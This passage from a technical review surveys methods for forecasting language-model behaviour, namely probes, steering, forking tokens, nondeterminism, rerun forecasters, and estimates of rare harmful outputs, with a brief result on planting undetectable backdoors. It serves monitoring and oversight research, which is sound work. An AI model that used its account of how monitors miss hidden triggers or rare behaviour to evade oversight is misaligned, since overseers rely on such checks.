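To check whether the models use what the probes read, both research groups changed the activations by *steering*, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation vector at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, and α sets the strength and the sign.

Cox and colleagues found that steering along the probe's direction reversed more answers than steering along random directions of the same size, especially in the larger models. At high strengths, the random directions still reversed about half of the answers, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing between two options. In one case, the steered model claimed that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In others, it stated correct facts and then gave an answer that contradicted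 them.

In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, the strongest steering reversed 11% to 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song and the only available tool was for setting the volume, the model normally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it set the volume to 100 and called this the correct action.

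These results show that the direction affects the answer, but they don't show when the model settles on it. Both groups steered the model throughout the generated text, including the tokens where it stated its answer or called the tool, so the steering may have changed those tokens directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer begins.

Results were also weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Cox and colleagues found a lower AUROC than in the chat models on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. They suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they have written. The signal for tool use was strong in this model too, so the difference between reasoning and chat models may depend on the task.

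### Will the reasoning finish?

Some reasoning models run out of tokens before they finish reasoning. Oladri and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of those right. It was still reasoning at the limit on the other 87, and got 11.5% of those right. Detecting these unfinished runs early would therefore save a lot of computation and predict most failures.

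In a second run, Oladri and colleagues trained linear probes at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens into the chain. The probes' AUROC was between 0.561 and 0.615. A classifier that used only the repetitiveness of the text, the token count and the model's uncertainty about its next tokens scored between 0.533 and 0.595. The probes' average lead was 0.035, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance (permutation test, p = 0.063). The scores may be slightly too high, because they counted any AUROC below 0.5 as if it were the same distance above 0.5.

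A problem's difficulty predicts the outcome better. AIME problems are numbered from 1 to 15 and get harder towards the end. In the first run, the model finished 18 of the 59 problems numbered 11 to 15, and 95 of the other 141. Predicting that the model will finish problems 1 to 10 but not 11 to 15 gives an AUROC of about 0.66, with no access to the model. The comparison is not exact because the labels come from different runs, but any practical probe would have to beat this rule.

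Both runs used greedy decoding on the same problems, but the number of finished chains rose from 113 to 124, so at least 11 problems had a different outcome. Forecasts on hard problems have also been weak for another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's success became harder to predict on some sets of problems when it reasoned for longer.

### The next option named or the final answer?

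A model that weighs several options in its chain of thought has to name them. Just before it names one, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe could pick up this signal and appear to have found the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined this by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the option about to appear and one to predict the final answer.

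In their main experiment, Han and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B solve synthetic logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They turned off its thinking mode and asked it to write out its reasoning as ordinary text. Using only runs that ended in the correct answer, they took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the text had not yet named the correct one. This gave 353 positions. The table shows each probe's accuracy, with the chance level in parentheses.

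| Model | Candidate about to appear | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The final answer became readable when the Qwen model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer was first mentioned in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.18. It rose to 0.86 one token before the mention and fell to 0.39 two tokens after it.

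In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activation vector before one candidate's name with the one before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the second name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The signal for the next name evidently had little effect on the final answer.

The probe for the final answer was sensitive enough to detect some signals. When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the answer to the activations, at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 0.317. The probe could still have missed a fainter signal or one in a different form.

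The answers to the puzzles also don't seem to exist early. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning, so it's not surprising that a probe couldn't find the answer before the model had worked it out. The experiment shows that a high score just before an option's name may be unrelated to the final answer. It doesn't explain how a probe can succeed at the start of a chain, when the model may not be about to name any option.

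Han and colleagues then found a case with the opposite result. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with thinking turned on, and used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, which reads the whole chain so far. They tested it wherever the next option letter in the text differed from the model's final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat it by 23. The final answer was readable even before the chain had mentioned any option, with a lead of 40 points.

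This experiment also shows that the probe was predicting the model's answers and not just solving the questions. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

The counterexample shows that the option about to appear doesn't always dominate what a probe can read. It doesn't establish why, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles.

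The type of probe seems to matter. Han and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Redux, using a probe given only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the chain, the probe matched the final answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for a constant guess. For the same model, Boppana and colleagues used a probe given all of the chain, and it averaged 64.5% over the chain. Anyone who reports an early answer can check for this problem by also training a probe for the next option at the same positions.

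### Why some answers should not be readable early

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that some answers can't be read until late in the chain. A transformer with 40 layers processes a text in 40 rounds of computation. A longer text increases the amount of computation in each round but not the number of rounds. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it gets another 40 rounds that can build on the earlier ones. A chain of 1,000 tokens therefore allows a much longer sequence of dependent steps than a single pass over the prompt.

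In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits that may get wider as the input grows but not deeper. They later showed that a transformer can solve more problems if it writes intermediate steps. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input, it can track any process with a fixed number of states. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many important problems are inherently sequential, so more parallel computation can't replace the sequential steps they require.

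The standard example uses five objects in a row. Each instruction rearranges them, for instance by swapping the first two or moving the last to the front. The task is to find the final order after a long list of instructions. There are only 120 possible orders. Each step is easy for a model with a chain of thought, because it can write down the current order after every instruction, but a model without one has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of rounds of computation.

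David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the task for lists of every length. With four objects instead of five, constant depth is enough.

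The same limit applies to anyone trying to read the answer early. A probe on the prompt activations adds a small, fixed amount of computation to a fixed-depth network, so the two together still have a fixed depth. If the target always finds the right order by writing out its steps, a probe that could read this order from the prompt activations for lists of any length would solve the task at constant depth, which the conjecture rules out. Forced answering adds only a few passes, so it fails for the same reason. Halfway through the chain, half of the instructions remain, and the predictor faces the same problem with a shorter list.

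The argument applies to the worst case as lists grow without bound, not to any particular length. A network could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 instructions. If each round takes one or two layers, a 40-layer network has enough depth for far longer lists, although training may never produce this solution. The argument also applies only if the target gets the right answer. A model that makes mistakes by applying a simple rule may be easy to predict on the same lists.

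The theory also doesn't identify which real questions require many sequential steps. No one has proved that a GPQA-Diamond question does, and the gradual rise in readability that Boppana and colleagues measured could have other causes, such as a chain that recalls relevant facts one at a time. The only way to find out how early the answer to a given kind of question is readable is to measure it.

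## Long texts and choices left to chance

Predicting a whole text is harder than predicting a final answer, which is often just one letter or number. The predictor has to get hundreds or thousands of tokens right, and when the model samples, many of those tokens depend on random draws that have not happened yet.

### How errors add up

A predictor that matches 99% of tokens already fails on most 100-token passages if its errors are independent. The chance that it reproduces a 500-token text exactly is

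0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

or less than 1%. To have an even chance, it would need to match 99.86% of tokens. A predictor that matches 99.9% does no better on a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens than the first one does on 500.

Real errors cluster because some texts are much harder to predict than others, so exact copies are more common than the formula for independent errors suggests. For example, a predictor might get 0.1% of tokens wrong in nine texts out of ten and 9.1% wrong in the tenth. It would match 99% of tokens on average and copy about 55% of 500-token texts exactly. Xia and colleagues saw a mild version of this in draft models, where entire drafts passed the check more often than a constant acceptance rate would imply.

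An early error also affects everything after it. A predictor that writes alone, like a draft model without the target's corrections, soon continues a different text from the target's. With an error rate of 1%, the first mismatch comes after about 100 tokens on average. If errors were independent, two 500-token texts would differ in about five places, but in practice they may have little in common after the first mismatch. This lowers every measure of partial agreement, but it doesn't make an exact copy less likely, since a single mismatch already rules one out.

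### Forking tokens

The effect of changing a token depends on where it occurs. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" will probably develop differently from one that begins "Billy woke up in a spaceship", while many other substitutions change only the style. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues proposed in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) that texts contain a few *forking tokens*, which lead to a very different outcome if replaced with another likely token.

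They tested this on GPT-3.5. The model first wrote an answer with greedy decoding. At every position t in that answer, the researchers took each alternative token w with a probability of at least 5%, put it in place of the original, and let the model finish the text 30 times. They then computed the distribution of final answers at that position,

o_t = Σ p(w) · o_(t,w)

where p(w) is the probability of token w and o_(t,w) is the distribution of final answers after it. A statistical test looked for positions at which o_t changes abruptly.

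On one question about an American actress, the model initially favoured the correct answer, Robin Tunney, with a probability of about 40%. At token 34 it wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and nearly all continuations from there ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some choices that changed the answer were much less obvious, such as whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote the word "by" in one school math problem.

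The share of questions with at least one abrupt change was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for MMLU, 27% for GSM8K, 7% for short stories and 0% for keeping track of a flipped coin. Each figure comes from only about 30 questions. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely the model was to reach the end of a text without sampling a token that strongly shifts the outcome. The averages for the seven tasks were low, from 13% to 33%, because the many small chances of sampling such a token add up over a text.

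Thirty continuations per token give noisy estimates, however. If an answer has a true probability of 50%, an estimate from 20 samples is typically off by 11 percentage points, and one from 1,000 samples by 1.6. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), drew at least 200 continuations per alternative for 100 MMLU questions, using Llama-3-8B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, and the noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected if it came only from sampling. The distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, with sharp changes at a few positions. Most tokens therefore have little effect on the outcome, at least for multiple-choice questions with fairly short reasoning.

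Finding forks this way takes far more computation than running the model. The first study used about a million tokens per question. Bigelow and colleagues later cut the computation about fourfold by pooling samples from neighbouring positions, without losing accuracy at the forks. The method is still a research tool and can't replace a forecast that needs little computation.

### Where the model is uncertain

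A single forward pass shows how uncertain the model is about the next token, though not whether the choice matters. The usual measure is *entropy*,

H = −Σ p · log p

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. With the natural logarithm, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About 51% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the top token had a probability above 99.8%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Sampling therefore almost always picks the same token as greedy decoding at about half of the positions, and most of the randomness comes from a minority of positions.

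The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Those with the highest were often words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "however", "because" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks. When they changed the sampling temperature separately for the two groups, lowering it at forks hurt the model's accuracy considerably more than lowering it at the other tokens.

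This shows that the high-entropy tokens matter as a group, but not that each one is a fork in Bigelow's sense. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning the solution, and that most only varied the phrasing. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities when both lead to the same answer. Entropy is therefore a good guide to where a predictor will miss the exact token, but not to where the outcome is still open.

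### Greedy decoding on real hardware

The same model can write different texts for the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should remove chance. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

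Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order normally varies because the number of requests the server processes together varies. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people assume the order varies because a graphics chip runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but this is normally not the cause, since repeating the same computation on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

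The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one run. In another run, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The two texts differ from that token on, and a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens over which a small difference can grow.

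Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding at three levels of numerical precision. At each level, they used twelve configurations that combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, the output differed between at least two configurations on more than 90% of the problems under BF16, the 16-bit format that most people use. With 32-bit numbers, it differed on only 2.2%. Because each problem was run twelve times, any two runs would match more often than all twelve did.

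The final results varied much less than the texts. Across the twelve configurations under BF16, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point on MATH-500 and 9 points on the 2024 AIME, where each of the 30 problems is worth more than 3 points. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, because problems that flip from right to wrong can cancel out those that flip the other way. The length of the model's reasoning on a single AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't write long chains of thought. Rounding may also explain why two greedy runs by Oladri and colleagues finished different numbers of AIME problems.

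Changing the number format on the same chip has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and found different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Changing only the batch size has less consistent effects. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B ran one prompt alone and then in batches of different sizes. Compared with the output from the prompt run alone, the output changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 but was the same in batches of 32 and 128.

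Developers can remove most of these differences, though the fixes have drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues stored the parameters in 16 bits but calculated in 32, which reduced the share of MATH-500 problems where the texts differed to under 3.4%. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different texts with standard software and only one with the new version. Without such measures, a predictor that matches one greedy run exactly can still fail to match the next.

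### Forecasting the activations of an answer

Some properties of a text are predictable even when its exact words are not. If a user asks for a poem about winter, ten sampled poems will use different words but have similar subjects and styles. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, tried to capture what such answers have in common by predicting their average activations from the prompt.

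He and Jiralerspong ran Qwen3.5-9B on 500,000 prompts from real chats and sampled four answers to each. For each answer, they averaged the activation vectors of all its tokens at one middle layer to get a single vector of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a second network, the *metamodel*, to predict the mean of the four answers' vectors. The simplest version was linear and used only the last prompt token. A larger, three-layer version divided the prompt into 32 stretches and used the average activations of each. They also trained two versions that predict how widely the answers vary. One assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and the other, called a flow model, learns to generate possible answer vectors from random noise.

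The table shows R² for the predicted means. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than using the same average vector for every prompt. The metamodels were trained only on the chat prompts. WeirdChat is a collection of prompts that led to unexpected behaviour, and IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions.

| Metamodel | Part of the prompt used | Chat prompts | WeirdChat | IFEval |
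|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | last token | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Three-layer network | 32 averages | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Three-layer network | all tokens | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Flow model | 32 averages | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

A high R² shows that the prompt largely determines the average content of the answer, but not that the metamodel has learned much about Qwen3.5-9B in particular, because the prompt alone reveals the subject, the language and often the format of any sensible answer. He and Jiralerspong tested this by replacing the prompt activations with those of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. With 100,000 training prompts, R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. When the target was Gemma 4 12B, it fell from 0.85 to 0.82. Most of the forecast therefore relies on information that another model also extracts from the prompt.

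Forecasts of how much the answers vary were less reliable. On new chat prompts, the bell-curve version ranked prompts by the variation in their answers with a correlation of 0.83, but it overestimated the variation by about half. On WeirdChat, the correlation was 0.61 and the predicted variation was nearly twice the actual variation. For Gemma 4, the bell-curve version's ranking was no better than chance, and the flow model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.37.

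He and Jiralerspong then asked whether the predicted vectors still contain signs of particular behaviours. They trained probes on the activations of real answers and applied them to the forecasts for 532 new WeirdChat prompts. The behaviours fell into four groups:

- any of the unexpected behaviours in the collection
- safety failures
- content about self-harm or eating disorders
- deception and false claims about what the model can do

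In all four groups, the three-layer network's forecasts gave better precision across the range of recall than a classifier trained directly on the prompt activations, though some of the gains were small. Forecasting the whole range of possible answers was not consistently better than forecasting their mean. For this test, He and Jiralerspong added other WeirdChat prompts to the metamodels' training data, which made it easier than the tests in the table. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, produced the labels, and people did not check them extensively.

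These forecasts use only the prompt, so they give every sampled answer to it the same score, even if a behaviour appears in only one of four. Averaging over tokens also discards their order, so the vector can indicate that an answer will be about medication but not what its first sentence will be.

### Forecasting reruns and altered inputs

A different approach uses one finished run to predict what further runs would do. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models to make two such predictions. The first is *rerun consistency*, the chance that the target model would give the same final answer again. The second is how much less often it would give that answer without a particular part of the prompt.

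To get the labels, the researchers ran the target ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version. If 7 of 10 runs give the same answer, each of those 7 runs has a consistency of 6/9, or 0.67. If removing a sentence reduces an answer's frequency from 8 in 10 to 2 in 10, that sentence's effect is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. The forecaster is a copy of the target with a small extra network, and the researchers trained both parts on these labels. The forecaster reads the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer in one pass.

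The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. FEVEROUS contains claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, RuleTaker logic problems, and TreeCut math word problems. As baselines, Levy and colleagues gave the same runs to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and used the probability the target assigned to its own final answer. The table shows rank correlations with the measured rerun consistency.

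| Predictor | FEVEROUS | RuleTaker | TreeCut | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the final answer | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The forecaster's large overall lead comes mainly from RuleTaker. On FEVEROUS, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the forecaster without training on the target, and no method did well on TreeCut. The labels may be part of the difficulty, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of consistency. The results were stronger for a second target, Qwen3.5-2B (0.74 for the forecaster and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6), but they don't include TreeCut.

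The forecaster predicted the effect of removing part of the prompt with a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.67 for GPT-5.4. A baseline that measured the final answer's attention to each part reached 0.16. The two large models did nearly as well as the forecaster but used more than 10,000 times as much computation, by the researchers' estimate.

The chain of thought helped with both questions, but much more with rerun consistency. Without it, the correlation for rerun consistency fell from 0.57 to 0.32. For altered prompts it fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, as long as the forecaster could reread the prompt after the answer. The prompt and the answer seem to be mostly enough to work out which parts of the prompt matter, while the chain of thought contains additional signs of how firmly the model arrived at its answer.

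The forecasters transferred poorly to new kinds of question. When Levy and colleagues trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, the correlation for rerun consistency was 0.24 on FEVEROUS, 0.12 on TreeCut and 0.01 on RuleTaker. Further training on the third dataset raised these to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44.

The forecaster needs a finished run, so it saves only the repeated runs otherwise needed to find out whether the answer was due to chance. Consistency across reruns also indicates how much chance limits any forecast of a single run from the prompt.

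### Agents

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or running commands, and uses the results to choose its next action. Predicting its second action requires predicting both the first action and what the search engine or the computer will return. Even a perfect copy of the model would not show what a website will return. Suppose a predictor gets the action right 90% of the time and the result right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets a full step right 72% of the time and ten steps in a row only about 4% of the time.

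Guessing one action ahead is easier, because the predictor has all the results so far. *Speculative Actions* (2025) applies the idea of speculative decoding to agents. While the main model is working out its next action, a faster model guesses it, and the system starts carrying out the guess. If the main model then chooses the same action, it is already running. Otherwise the system discards the guess. In tests that included chess, online shopping and web search, the faster model guessed the next action correctly up to 55% of the time.

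This is a best case, and like an acceptance rate, it measures only guesses that start from the agent's real history. At 55% per step, a predictor with independent errors would get five actions in a row right about 5% of the time, even if it were given the correct result after each action. The system also has to limit itself to guesses it can safely undo, such as an unnecessary search whose result it can discard, which rules out actions like sending an email.

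## Rare behaviour and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the scores so far are averages over prompts that resemble the predictor's training prompts. But the behaviour people most want to predict may be very rare, and users send prompts unlike any the predictor was trained on.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Suppose a model does something harmful on 1 in 10,000 prompts, and a predictor catches 99% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other prompts. Out of a million prompts, 100 lead to the behaviour, and the predictor flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 prompts. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%.

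This predictor is right on 99% of all prompts, and its AUROC is at least 0.98. For half of its alarms to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

The alarms can still be useful if there is enough computing power for a second check. Running the target model in full on only the flagged prompts would take about 1% of the computation of running it on every prompt, and would find 99 of the 100 cases.

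Small test sets can't measure such low false-alarm rates. If a set has fewer than 100 harmless prompts, a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no hit rate at 1% false alarms for its smallest sets. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

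Examples of the behaviour itself are even harder to collect, because a thousand natural ones would take about ten million recorded runs. Researchers may therefore have to write prompts that provoke the behaviour, and these may look quite different from the prompts that cause it in practice.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs without identifying the prompts that cause it. Random sampling doesn't work if the behaviour is rare enough, because the sample will probably contain no cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four alternatives on transformers with one, two and four layers.

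The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or Python code. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was limited to roughly 65,536 model runs.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more likely and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) is its new probability, each sampled input that causes the event counts as p(x)/q(x). An input that is 1,000 times as likely under q counts as 1/1,000. ITGIS adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that make the event more likely. MHIS changes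 one token at a time in a random walk through possible inputs, so it can also find tokens that cause the event only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations and don't need to find an input that causes the event. QLD splits each recorded activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit.

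The table shows the average loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The last row shows the average loss when the best-fitting constant is used as the estimate for every token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
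| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew. But before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton corrected each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. They also point out that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long texts or actions, while their experiments covered only single tokens under greedy decoding.

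In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without the correction. Importance sampling often found no input that caused the event, so its estimate was exactly zero. They also tested a new method, GA-AMLS, which works in stages. Each stage keeps the activation vectors that come closest to producing the token and makes altered copies of them, and the next stage applies a stricter requirement. If a tenth of the vectors pass at each of eight stages, the estimate is one in 100 million.

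The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD and both importance sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate, so someone checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer QLD.

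Importance sampling can also work for whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws samples from a steered version of the target that misbehaves more often. In tests on flattery and invented facts, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

A search for inputs that trigger rare behaviour can fail completely if the trigger is well hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions such as secure digital signatures, whoever trains a classifier can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect by querying it. Under the same kind of assumptions, for some training methods based on random features, no efficient test can detect the behaviour even by inspecting the classifier's weights and training data.

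### From a small test to many prompts

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues use a small sample of prompts to forecast the largest risk among many (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). For each test prompt, they measure the probability that a sampled response shows a harmful behaviour. This probability is informative even if every response in an ordinary test was harmless.

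Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 0.0001 probability of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

To forecast the highest probability, Jones and colleagues convert p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which

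ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose p exceeds 0.0003 (−ln p = 8) for one prompt in 100 and 0.0025 (−ln p = 6) for one in 1,000. The factor is 6/8, or 0.75, so the forecast is that p will exceed 0.011 (−ln p = 4.5) for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.034 (−ln p ≈ 3.4) for one in 100,000.

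The main tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because this takes only one forward pass. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ones. The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

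| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. Of the forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 test prompts, 86% were within a factor of ten.

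In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked whether the keyword appeared. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. But they sampled at least 100 responses for each of 10,000 prompts, so measuring these probabilities this way takes a lot of computation.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test used, far fewer than the billions a public service receives. They also depend on users sending the same kinds of prompt as the developer tested, but attackers change their prompts when one approach fails. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method to agents and fine-tunes them to make their worst cases easier to forecast.

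### The same probe on new inputs

Several studies have tested probes both on data like their training data and on new kinds of data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests from XSTest, the benchmark of similarly worded safe and unsafe requests. Tsatsos then tested them on OR-Bench, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained five types of probe on 29 datasets to recognise malicious prompts, then retrained them without one of the datasets and tested them on it.

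The table compares AUROCs from these studies with those of the probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions to predict whether the target would answer correctly.

| What the probe predicts | Target | Familiar data | New data | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 (trivia) | 0.680 (Olympic medals), 0.534 (GSM8K) | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
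| Correct answer | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.826 (trivia) | 0.770 (Olympic medals), 0.499 (GSM8K) | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Harmful request | Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.908 (XSTest) | 0.669 (OR-Bench) | Tsatsos |
| Harmful request | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 0.931 (XSTest) | 0.840 (OR-Bench) | Tsatsos |
| Malicious prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 (all datasets) | 0.81–0.92 (dataset left out) | David and colleagues |

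Only the first two rows are about the target's output. The others are about the prompt. They show how well a probe works on new inputs, but they don't measure fidelity, because a model may answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

Probes don't always score lower on new data. On simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", the trivia probes' AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.86, higher than on trivia for five of the six models. The same probes were close to chance on GSM8K, so numbers alone can't explain the low scores there. A more likely reason is that GSM8K problems take several steps.

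A probe may also score lower on new data because the new questions are harder for any probe to predict. When Boppana and colleagues further trained their MMLU-trained probe for DeepSeek-R1 on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions, its fidelity on GPQA-Diamond rose only from 67.77% to 67.78%. This fits the explanation that most of the drop came from the questions being harder rather than unfamiliar, though 19 questions may be too few to teach a probe much.

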